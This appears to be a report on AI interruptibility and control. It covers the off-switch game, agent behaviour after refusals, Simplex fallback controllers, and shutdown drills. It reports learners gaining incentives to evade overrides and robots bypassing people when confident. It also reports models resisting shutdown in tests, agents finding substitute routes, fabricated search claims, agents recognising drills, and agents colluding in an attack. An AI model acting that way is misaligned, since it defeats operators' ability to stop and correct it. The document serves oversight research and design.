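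Earlier work attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy). But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still behaved like Q-learning, so Langlois and Everitt conclude that the difference depends on the quantity the algorithm ends up optimising. Algorithms that directly maximise the reward they actually receive have an incentive to get round overrides.

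That result is worrying for language models, since developers commonly train them by adjusting the policy directly towards higher reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. The experiments used tiny environments and up to 100 million training steps, so they are weak evidence about how a large model would behave, but the reassuring theorems about Q-learning do not cover such a model either.

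### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility requires an agent to learn nothing from an override. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats an override as evidence of what the person wants. In the game, a robot whose only aim is to benefit a person is considering an action, but does not know the action's value to that person. The robot can act without waiting for the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

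Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

*acting alone = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2*

*deferring to a perfect judge = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6*

The robot gains 4 by deferring, which is the loss the person prevents by blocking the bad action. If the person is always right, deferring is never worse than acting alone, and it is better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

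Now suppose the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, blocking some good actions and allowing some bad ones:

*deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e*

At *e* = 0.4, deferring and acting alone are both worth 2, and at higher values of *e* the robot does better to bypass the person. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, where *p* is at least one half, the advantage of deferring is 10 × (1 − *p* − *e*). The robot should therefore defer only when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

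| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which the advantage vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A very confident robot thus has almost no reason to accept correction, even from a careful person. This is sometimes appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also replace the fixed error rate with a more realistic assumption, that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

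If designers made a robot less certain than its evidence warrants to try to make it more deferential, it would be less useful because it would make more wrong choices. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### Objections to the game

The result depends on the robot's beliefs being accurate. If people err 5 per cent of the time, deferring in the example is worth 5.5. A robot that wrongly believes they err half the time values deferring at only 1, so it acts alone, which is worth 2. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes this objection to Ryan Carey, who showed that a robot with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality can remain impossible to correct even within the framework meant to prevent that. Operators cannot easily check what a robot believes about human error, so the natural remedy, better calibration, is hard to verify.

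Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the action's true value in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out the value, and then decide. With perfect information from elsewhere, this would be worth 6, which is more than 6 − 10*e* whenever the person makes any mistakes.

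The game also has no penalty for asking. If the delay from each question reduced the payoff by 1, the advantage at a 10 per cent error rate would fall from 3 to 2, and a reduction of more than 3 would remove it. Human review does delay AI agents, so an agent that took these delays into account would have a reason to ask less often.

The robot may also know something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

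| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. Under the best joint policy, the agent therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

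In this example, if the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. They also find cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the agent defer less. The file example is another reason for an approval prompt to show what the agent knows.

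A more basic objection is that nobody builds today's language-model agents to calculate a person's benefit under uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) keeps the choice between acting and asking, but the incentive to ask comes from rewards in training. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's related hope that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance in training will produce an agent that stays open to correction. The agent then doesn't need the right beliefs about people, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Researchers have found that some models sometimes resist being shut down in tests.

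### What language-model agents do after a refusal

A language-model agent can adapt to a refusal by reading it, without any training. On GitLab, when a user rejects an agent's action, the agent may try another approach or stop. Researchers have measured what several models do after a rejection, and the results vary greatly.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) placed a policy check between five Qwen models and the tools of a simulated customer-service desk. When the check blocked a call, the agent in one condition learned only that the call had not run, while in the other it also learned which rule the call broke and received a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

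| | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Actions later carried out after meeting the requirement | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The explanation reduced repeated attempts and helped agents find the proper route, but overall task success rose by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Recovery rates were low partly because the rules forbade some actions outright, so those actions had no proper route. None of the blocked calls ran, so the agents' persistence only wasted time.

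Small models may repeat a failed call because the failure is in their transcript. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely such models were to choose a given call from four candidates. The probability rose from 0.06 before the failure appeared in the transcript to 0.54 afterward. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because the instruction had to name the call.

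More capable agents have done better in some tests. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs of office tasks. In 30 runs, the agent still had an item to finish when it learned that using the tool would count towards its target, and it set the item aside every time. A typical group had only 84 runs, so the true rate of forbidden tool use in that group could still be as high as 3.5 per cent. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes Claude Code agents that were asked to check a server's free disk space and met a notice denying them access. They declined to continue even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the check.

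A capable agent can also respond to a refusal by turning to another source. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took the articles needed to answer 557 questions out of a search index. An ordinary search tool still returned irrelevant passages, while a modified one returned a refusal with a message that it had found nothing reliable. The table gives the share of questions on which each agent said it did not know, averaged over two question sets.

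| Agent | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, with advance instruction to say "unknown" | Refusal with explanation | Refusal that also suggests answering "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

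Sonnet and Opus, the two Claude models, mostly answered from memory and were right on 39 per cent of the questions. The tool had only reported a failed search, and nobody had forbidden them to answer, so they were not disobeying. But their behaviour shows that blocking one way of doing a task may have little effect on an agent that has another. The Claude models responded more to an instruction given in advance than to the tool's message, while the Qwen models did the reverse, so an operator cannot assume that a refusal that works on one model will work on another.

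The experiments cover forbidden tools, failed calls and missing information, mostly in short simulated tasks. Operators most need to know how often a capable agent looks for a substitute when a person withdraws a permission halfway through a long task, but this can only be inferred. Stronger agents seem likely to repeat calls less and find more alternatives, which would make repeated calls a poor warning sign.

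### Remembered refusals and training on overrides

An agent with stored memory can carry a refusal into later tasks. Suppose an operator blocks payments to a supplier for a week while staff check its bank details, and the harness saves the note "payments to this supplier are refused". After the operator restores the permission, the agent may read the note and leave the supplier unpaid. Similarly, a note that payments above £500 need approval could lead the agent to favour smaller payments. These effects follow from how stored notes work, but the studies of refusal above did not measure them. Saving the reason and an end date with each refusal would help, as would deleting the note when the operator lifts the restriction.

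Training on logs can make such effects permanent. A typical log records the model's request as the model's action and the refusal as the environment's response, which is the arrangement that made both algorithms abandon the short route. The model may learn to stop making the refused request, which is often what the operator wants, but the training alone does not determine what it will do instead.

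Suppose that after a refusal, an agent stops and reports the problem in 70 per cent of runs, finishes the task by a permitted route in 25 per cent, and finishes it by a route the operator would have forbidden in 5 per cent. If a developer trains the model to imitate only the runs that finished the task, 5 of every 30 examples, or 17 per cent, use the forbidden route, and none show the agent stopping. If the developer instead removes the forbidden runs and counts a justified stop as a success, stopping makes up 74 per cent of the examples.

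That arithmetic is an inference about agents, but some measurements are consistent with it. Search-R1's training had rewarded only answers that matched the correct one, never "unknown". When the search tool refused its requests, the model searched more, and in 72 per cent of its wrong runs it claimed to have found something it had never seen. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured how readily models abandoned a familiar action before and after training on outcomes. Training made them switch more where switching was rewarded and less where it was not. But if the original training text contained few examples of switching, the models switched even less after training on outcomes.

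An agent that almost never asks for permission is therefore unlikely to start asking just because developers reward it for finishing tasks. Developers would first have to give it examples of asking, then reward it for asking. They should also keep overrides in the log with the operator's reason, since the lorry example shows what an agent fails to learn when the interrupted runs are missing.

### Trading halts and known thresholds

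Stock markets provide evidence of how people adapt to an automatic stop when they know its threshold. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5 per cent move halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index fell 5 per cent that afternoon. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent in only about six minutes.

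On 7 January the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days, and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which a limit attracts prices towards it. A trader who plans to sell later in the day may sell at once if a halt looks likely, because the halt could prevent a later sale. Those early sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives other traders the same reason to hurry. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described this mechanism in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

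Four days is too short a period to separate the breaker's effect from other causes. The Chinese currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. On 11 January, with no breaker in force, the index fell another 5 per cent. The speed of the second fall on both days is better evidence of a magnet effect than the size of the losses, but frightened traders might have sold just as quickly without a limit.

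Studies of other markets disagree. Cho, Russell and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), examined trading in Taiwan, where no share could move more than 7 per cent in a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit was weak. Abad and Pascual, in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), found no such effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction and then resumed trading. In March 2020 the American market fell far enough to trigger a 15-minute halt on four days, but it did not reach the next threshold, a 13 per cent fall, on any of them.

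What happens when the limit is reached may explain part of the difference. A short auction delays a Spanish trader by a few minutes, whereas in China a further 2 per cent move could close the market until the next day. If agents adapt in a similar way, a pause that preserves their work should give them less reason to rush or to avoid a limit than a termination that discards it. This is an inference from the behaviour of people with money at stake, and an agent may have no comparable incentive unless its training has rewarded finishing before the stop.

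## Switching between a learned controller and a verified fallback

Developers can rarely predict how a learning system will behave after operators have overridden it a few hundred times. Control engineers can rely less on that prediction if they keep a simpler controller ready to take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has three parts:

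- a capable controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network trained to drive;
- a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to prove safe within stated limits;
- a monitor that checks the state of the system and gives authority to one controller or the other.

Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast new sorting program may contain bugs, but it is easy to check that its output is complete and in order. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the original list instead. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

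Developers could retrain the neural network every night without changing the fallback or redoing the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on the network. This holds only if the retrained network cannot alter the brakes, the sensors or the monitor. Safe interruptibility limits what a learner learns from an override, whereas Simplex is meant to keep the system safe regardless.

Nuclear regulators ask for diverse backups. But according to Foo's summary, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that diversity can raise or lower reliability, depending on how engineers arrange the parts. He thought a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working was more important.

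### When the fallback has to take over

A badly sorted list does no harm until someone uses it, but a bad throttle command takes effect at once. A vehicle's monitor must hand over control while the fallback can still prevent a collision:

*switching distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + speed × delay + margin*

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Braking takes 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m, and the vehicle covers another 10 m if half a second passes before the brakes act. A 1 m allowance for sensor error and a 2 m gap in front of the obstacle bring the switching distance, at which the fallback must take control, to 53 m.

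*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can still keep the system safe from there. Its monitor checks whether each proposed action would leave the system in a recoverable state one time step later. Suppose the vehicle is 56 m from the obstacle and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. If the learned controller proposes to hold the vehicle's speed, the vehicle will have 54 m left and need 53 m, so the monitor allows it. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the vehicle will have just under 54 m left and need about 54.4 m, so the fallback takes over.

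The calculation is only as accurate as its measurements. In the table, the fallback takes over when the monitor measures the distance to the obstacle as 53 m.

| What is wrong | Distance available | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53 m | 50 m | Stops 3 m short |
| The distance reading is 5 m too long | 48 m | 50 m | Hits at 4.5 m/s |
| The speed reading is 20 m/s, but the true speed is 22 m/s | 53 m | 59.4 m | Hits at 8 m/s |
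| The wet road allows braking of only 4 m/s² | 53 m | 60 m | Hits at 7.5 m/s |
| The icy road allows braking of only 2 m/s² | 53 m | 110 m | Hits at 15 m/s |

A 20 per cent error in the braking estimate uses up more than three times the margin. Designers could assume ice at all times, but the fallback would take control 113 m from every obstacle, and the learned controller would be of little use in town. The vehicle could instead estimate the road's grip as it drives. If a neural network makes that estimate, however, safety again depends on a learned component.

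Worn brakes cause the same error as a wet road. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so the original Simplex design no longer works for it. The monitor should also have its own sensors where possible, because if it shares a camera with the learned controller, both can miss the same obstacle.

### Returning control to the learned controller

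According to Phan and colleagues, the monitor in the original design disabled the capable controller after an unrecoverable action until someone re-enabled it by hand. This resembles a sealed-in safety order, which stays in force until an operator resets it. Requiring a manual reset gives people time to find the cause, but the vehicle has to run on the fallback in the meantime.

Automatic return is quicker, but it can cause oscillation if the monitor uses the same threshold in both directions. Suppose the fallback can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road, but the monitor's switching rule is based on 5 m/s². The fallback takes over 53 m from the obstacle, and the vehicle travels 10 m before the brakes act. After one second of braking, it is moving at 13 m/s with 26.5 m left, and the switching rule requires 26.4 m at that speed. If the monitor now returns control and the learned controller holds its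 speed, the vehicle covers the spare 10 cm in less than a hundredth of a second. The fallback then has to brake again, and the vehicle lurches towards the obstacle as control switches back and forth.

A wider threshold for returning control prevents this. If the monitor requires an extra 20 m, the vehicle would need 46.4 m at 13 m/s, so the fallback keeps braking and stops the vehicle about 14 m from the obstacle. The return rule still requires 23 m at a standstill, so if the obstacle is a parked lorry, the vehicle will wait until someone moves either the lorry or the vehicle.

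Phan and colleagues avoided that problem in a simulated rover by having the fallback brake to a stop, pick a safe direction at random, turn, and drive until it has enough room. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if an obstacle would be within 0.41 m at the next step. The learned controller gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

A fallback that steers is harder to verify than one that only brakes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks made while the system runs. Engineers can then use a more capable fallback, even another neural network, but they have to rely on the checks being correct.

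A minimum waiting time also limits oscillation. With a wait of five seconds, the monitor can return control to the learned controller at most 12 times a minute. The wait should apply only to the return, since the fallback may have to take over at any moment. The vehicle must still meet the distance rule when the wait ends. Waiting does little if nothing has changed. On the 737 MAX, MCAS waited five seconds before acting again, but the sensor reading was still false.

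### Retraining before the return

The learned controller may also repeat the mistake that made the system switch to the fallback. Phan and colleagues' version, Neural Simplex, retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in charge. The learned controller keeps proposing actions, which the system simulates one step ahead instead of carrying out. The training algorithm penalises actions that would have led to an unrecoverable state. For some systems, the monitor then simulates the retrained controller several steps ahead and returns control to it only if the fallback would not have to take over again during those steps.

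The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned controller without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points each time.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 43 | 8 |
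| Ran out of time | 35 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 907 | 970 |

Three million more steps of the original training helped less than these updates. Retraining was probably more efficient because it used situations the rover had met. However, the obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in a new field. The retrained controller made an unrecoverable proposal in 8 runs, so it still needed the fallback.

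Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already given, so the fallback switches the pump off. They deliberately undertrained the learned controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The fallback's guarantee covered only low blood sugar, but a patient who goes without insulin for too long becomes ill from high blood sugar.

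In a further experiment, Phan and colleagues tested what a controller should learn from an override. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using two algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable proposal, and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller received a penalty for its own proposal, and the run ended safely. Controllers trained on replacements made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties made none and completed all 500 steps of every run.

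The result complicates the advice to log the action that was carried out, advice that Langlois and Everitt's off-switch experiment supports. A controller trained only on corrected actions never learns that its own proposals were dangerous. But a penalty for triggering the monitor also gives a learner an incentive to bypass it. The pendulum controller had no way to do this, whereas an AI agent with access to its own software might.

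### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a similar arrangement, with a human pilot as the capable but unverified controller. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. The pilot can override it.

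The switching rule here is based on height. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s loses roughly 140 m during a 5 g pull-up to level flight, plus 100 m for each second it first spends rolling its wings level. If the roll takes one second, the system must act at about 240 m plus a margin.

The developers ranked their design priorities in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system interrupted them needlessly, they would switch it off, and it would then prevent no collisions. Acting late reduces needless interruptions, but it leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

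Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA, credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by about 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The saves are good evidence that the system works, but the counts exclude crashes it failed to prevent and needless pull-ups.

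A student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in training. Auto GCAS began the recovery, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull up harder. Popular Science reports that the system also saved two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. An unconscious pilot can't override the recovery, so the override doesn't weaken the protection in these cases. It could weaken the protection if a disoriented pilot wrongly believed that the aircraft was climbing and overrode the recovery.

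### A gate for robots run by AI agents

Auto GCAS avoids one hazard with one manoeuvre, whereas an AI agent that controls a robot may choose among many actions, each with its own hazards. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) tested a layer of software between such an agent and a simulated robot arm on a moving base. The software can allow a requested action, refuse it, refer it to a person, or modify it, for instance by reducing the arm's speed when people are nearby. It also monitors the action as it runs and can pause it or try to return the robot to a safe position.

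In one test, the robot shared its workspace with people, and a gate required human approval for riskier actions. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. Without the gate, all of these requests went ahead. But Qin and colleagues drew the approvals at random, with no person examining the requests, and they acknowledge that they tested the gate and not human judgement. If a careless reviewer approved a dangerous movement, the gate would correctly let it through.

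The software did less well once an action had started. Across 1,000 trials, it stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions before they began but detected 61.3 per cent of violations during execution. It detected a person coming too close in only 24.8 per cent of cases, largely because it ignored that signal in settings not meant for people. Attempts to return the robot to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3 per cent of the time, partly because some actions had no such state.

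The 61.3 per cent figure mostly reflects a detection rate chosen for the simulation. Qin and colleagues set the chance of detecting a violation at between 30 and 90 per cent, depending on the setting, with an average of 60 per cent. The result is therefore almost no guide to how well real sensors would detect violations.

If the software fails, it blocks all actions. Qin and colleagues warn that this fail-closed design could cause failures in time-critical work. A robot arm that freezes while holding a heavy load above someone is not in a safe state.

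### Manual control and older automation

A waterworks can't simply stop either, because its customers need water. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with eight partner agencies in December 2025, covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment. It tells operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

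Suppose a waterworks uses a learned controller to run its pumps when electricity is cheap. Its older automation could serve as the fallback, starting a pump when the tank falls to 30 per cent and stopping it at 90 per cent. The fallback costs more to run, but engineers can check it easily, and the wide gap between the two levels keeps the pump from switching on and off repeatedly. Staff have to maintain this equipment even if they rarely use it. If they install a larger pump, the learned controller may adapt, but someone has to check the fallback's fixed settings.

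Manual control is a weaker fallback if the staff are out of practice. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills people need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. They also advise that supplier contracts specify when operators can turn AI features off. Manual control can also be too slow. If the tank will run dry in 10 minutes and the nearest person who can run the pumps is 20 minutes away, the waterworks needs an automatic fallback.

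### Why many AI agents have no verified fallback

The vehicle's monitor could measure the distance to the obstacle and calculate how quickly that distance would shrink. An agent with an open-ended task, such as reorganising a company's customer records, usually has no equivalent measurement. The harm from its next email may depend on who reads it and what they do with it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that a minor error early in an agent's work can lead to high-impact actions later, and that people often supervise agents only intermittently.

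A verified fallback must also work from whatever state the agent has reached. Suppose the agent is moving 10,000 customer records from one database to another, and a monitor intervenes after 6,000. Stopping the agent or switching it to read-only access prevents further changes but leaves the records split between the two databases. Staff may take new orders in one while the warehouse looks in the other. A program that moved the records back could serve as a fallback, but someone would have to write and test it before the agent began. It would also have to preserve any changes staff had made to the 6,000 records since the move.

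For most open-ended tasks, nobody has built such a program, and the containment available is therefore less access or a stop.

A fallback is easier to provide for narrower tasks. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so an interrupted transfer leaves the old records unchanged. A coding agent can work on a copy of a program while the old version keeps running, and the company can switch to the new version after it passes the tests. This is close to Sha's sorting example, but passing the tests is weaker evidence than a check that covers the whole output, because the tests cover only the faults someone thought to look for.

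The company with the invoice agent could build a fallback for the agent's routine work. While the agent is restricted, a fixed program could pay approved suppliers their usual monthly amounts and hold everything else for a person.

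## Who may override, how it is tested and when a restriction is lifted

While a fixed program pays the regular suppliers, someone at the company has to decide when the invoice agent may start paying again. One employee should be able to withdraw the agent's payment tool on suspicion alone, but restoring it should require more evidence and a second person's agreement.

### Authority to restrict and authority to restore

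Suppose a day without the agent costs the company £2,000 in lost work, and a day with a faulty agent costs £100,000 on average. The company should then restrict the agent whenever the chance of a fault is above 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of £100,000 is £2,000. The same threshold applies to restoring it, but staff start from a higher estimate. Before any alert they might put the chance at 0.5 per cent, and one odd payment could raise it above 2 per cent. Once they know that the agent tried to evade a limit, they might put it at 50 per cent, and it takes much stronger evidence to bring that down to 2 per cent.

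Restricting an agent also makes it harder to gather evidence that the restriction can be safely lifted. A week without bad payments proves little if the agent could not make payments, so staff have to find the cause of the fault or test the agent with simulated tools.

A second person should agree before an agent's restriction is lifted, because an employee whose invoices are piling up has a reason to want the agent back. If two reviewers each independently miss a remaining fault 1 time in 10, both miss it 1 time in 100. If the second reviewer only reads the first one's summary, both miss it close to 1 time in 10. Chemical plants instead require approval to apply a bypass, because a bypass removes protection.

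Requiring two people to restore an agent can leave it idle over a weekend, which is usually tolerable. If the agent guards a network, the company needs two people on call who can restore the agent.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer trains the model and often runs it, the deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into use, and the user gives the agent its tasks. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should operate the kill switch when AI is part of a company's software. Both need one, because each can reach parts of the system that the other cannot.

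| | Can restrict or stop | Usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's output, for one customer or for all | Revoke credentials the deployer issued, or cancel a payment |
| Deployer | Tools, credentials, queues and the harness | Repair the model, or keep it running if the developer withdraws it |
| User | Their own task, and actions that need their approval | Stop agents working for other people |

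Any of the three should be able to stop the agent, and it should act only if all three allow it:

*agent may act = developer allows AND deployer allows AND user allows*

If the developer repairs a model and makes it available again, the deployer's own restriction stays in place. Otherwise the repair could restart an agent that the deployer had stopped for a different reason.

When a developer shuts down a model, deployers can lose access without warning. On 12 June 2026, an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, according to Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Contracts can specify in advance who must notify whom and what each party must do. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and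 Technology (NIST) wanted stronger contract terms on both. The participants also warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services.

At the same workshop, Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, advised organisations to list every role, key and token an AI system uses and to work out in advance what they can isolate without halting production. Without such a list, an organisation may stop far more than it needs to. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that those who cannot tell how far an incident has spread may end up suspending whole systems.

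### A stand-down drill

The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

Homeland Security Newswire describes a test called a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. For a group of 12 invoice agents it might go like this:

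1. Staff list the agents' credentials, programs, sub-agents and queues, and pick a moment when all 12 are busy.
2. One person gives the stop order and notes the time.
3. A tester sends a harmless request with each agent's credential. Every service should refuse it.
4. Someone checks each machine's operating system for programs that are still running, including scripts the agents started earlier.
5. Staff watch the queues in the harness and the payment service for longer than any cached authorisation lasts.
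6. They compare the payment service's own records with the time of the order.
7. They restore the agents and check that each has exactly its earlier access and that no payment goes out twice.

None of these checks relies on what the agents report, because an agent can output "I have stopped" while a script it started keeps running. The evidence should come from systems the agents cannot write to.

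The drill has to test the whole group of agents together. In the July incident, agents that should have worked separately communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Testing them one at a time could not have revealed this communication. If 11 of the 12 invoice agents stop within 20 seconds and the last one makes a payment three minutes later, the drill has failed.

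Homeland Security Newswire argues that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. Drills can put an upper limit on how often agents are likely to disobey, but they cannot provide that certainty.

### What clean drills prove

If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

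*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Drills | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Three hundred drills without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 successes in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. If one drill failed, the company would need about 475 drills in total to make the same claim.

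The drills must be independent. If one shared switch stops all 12 agents, stopping them 25 times tests the switch only 25 times, not 300, and the bound is about 11 per cent.

The figure also applies only to the system that staff tested. A new model may respond differently to a stop order, and a stored note may change what an agent does after receiving one. A new tool may keep its own queue, and a longer task may start more sub-agents. After any of these changes, the earlier drills no longer support the figure. A set of 300 drills takes a month at ten a day, so a company that changes its agents every few weeks may never finish one.

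Testing the parts separately makes this more manageable. The payment service's refusal of a revoked credential depends little on which model sends the request, so those results can remain valid after a change of model if the service and its settings stay the same. Whether an agent obeys a written instruction to stop depends entirely on the model. Staff have to start that count again when the model changes, which is another reason to rely on the credential.

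The bound also depends on agents behaving the same way in drills as in real use. An agent might recognise a drill from invented supplier names or a regular schedule, and behave better than usual. Running drills at random times during real work makes them harder to recognise.

Even an agent that cannot recognise a drill may be in a different state when someone really needs to stop it. If 1 run in 1,000 leads an agent into a state where it would evade a stop, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 drills on ordinary runs will include no such run. But operators stop agents that are misbehaving, and the dangerous runs could make up a large share of those. Records of real stops are therefore valuable, though there may be few of them. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed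 to evade them. Successful drills on cooperative agents cannot answer that question.

### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. ExecutiveGov explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but deployers may use them too.

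They centre on what the agencies call a control incident. According to the National Law Review, this covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action directed by an attacker counts as instructed. Paying a stranger could therefore be a control incident if the invoice agent did it on its own initiative, but not if it followed hidden instructions in a forged invoice, even though the company loses the same money.

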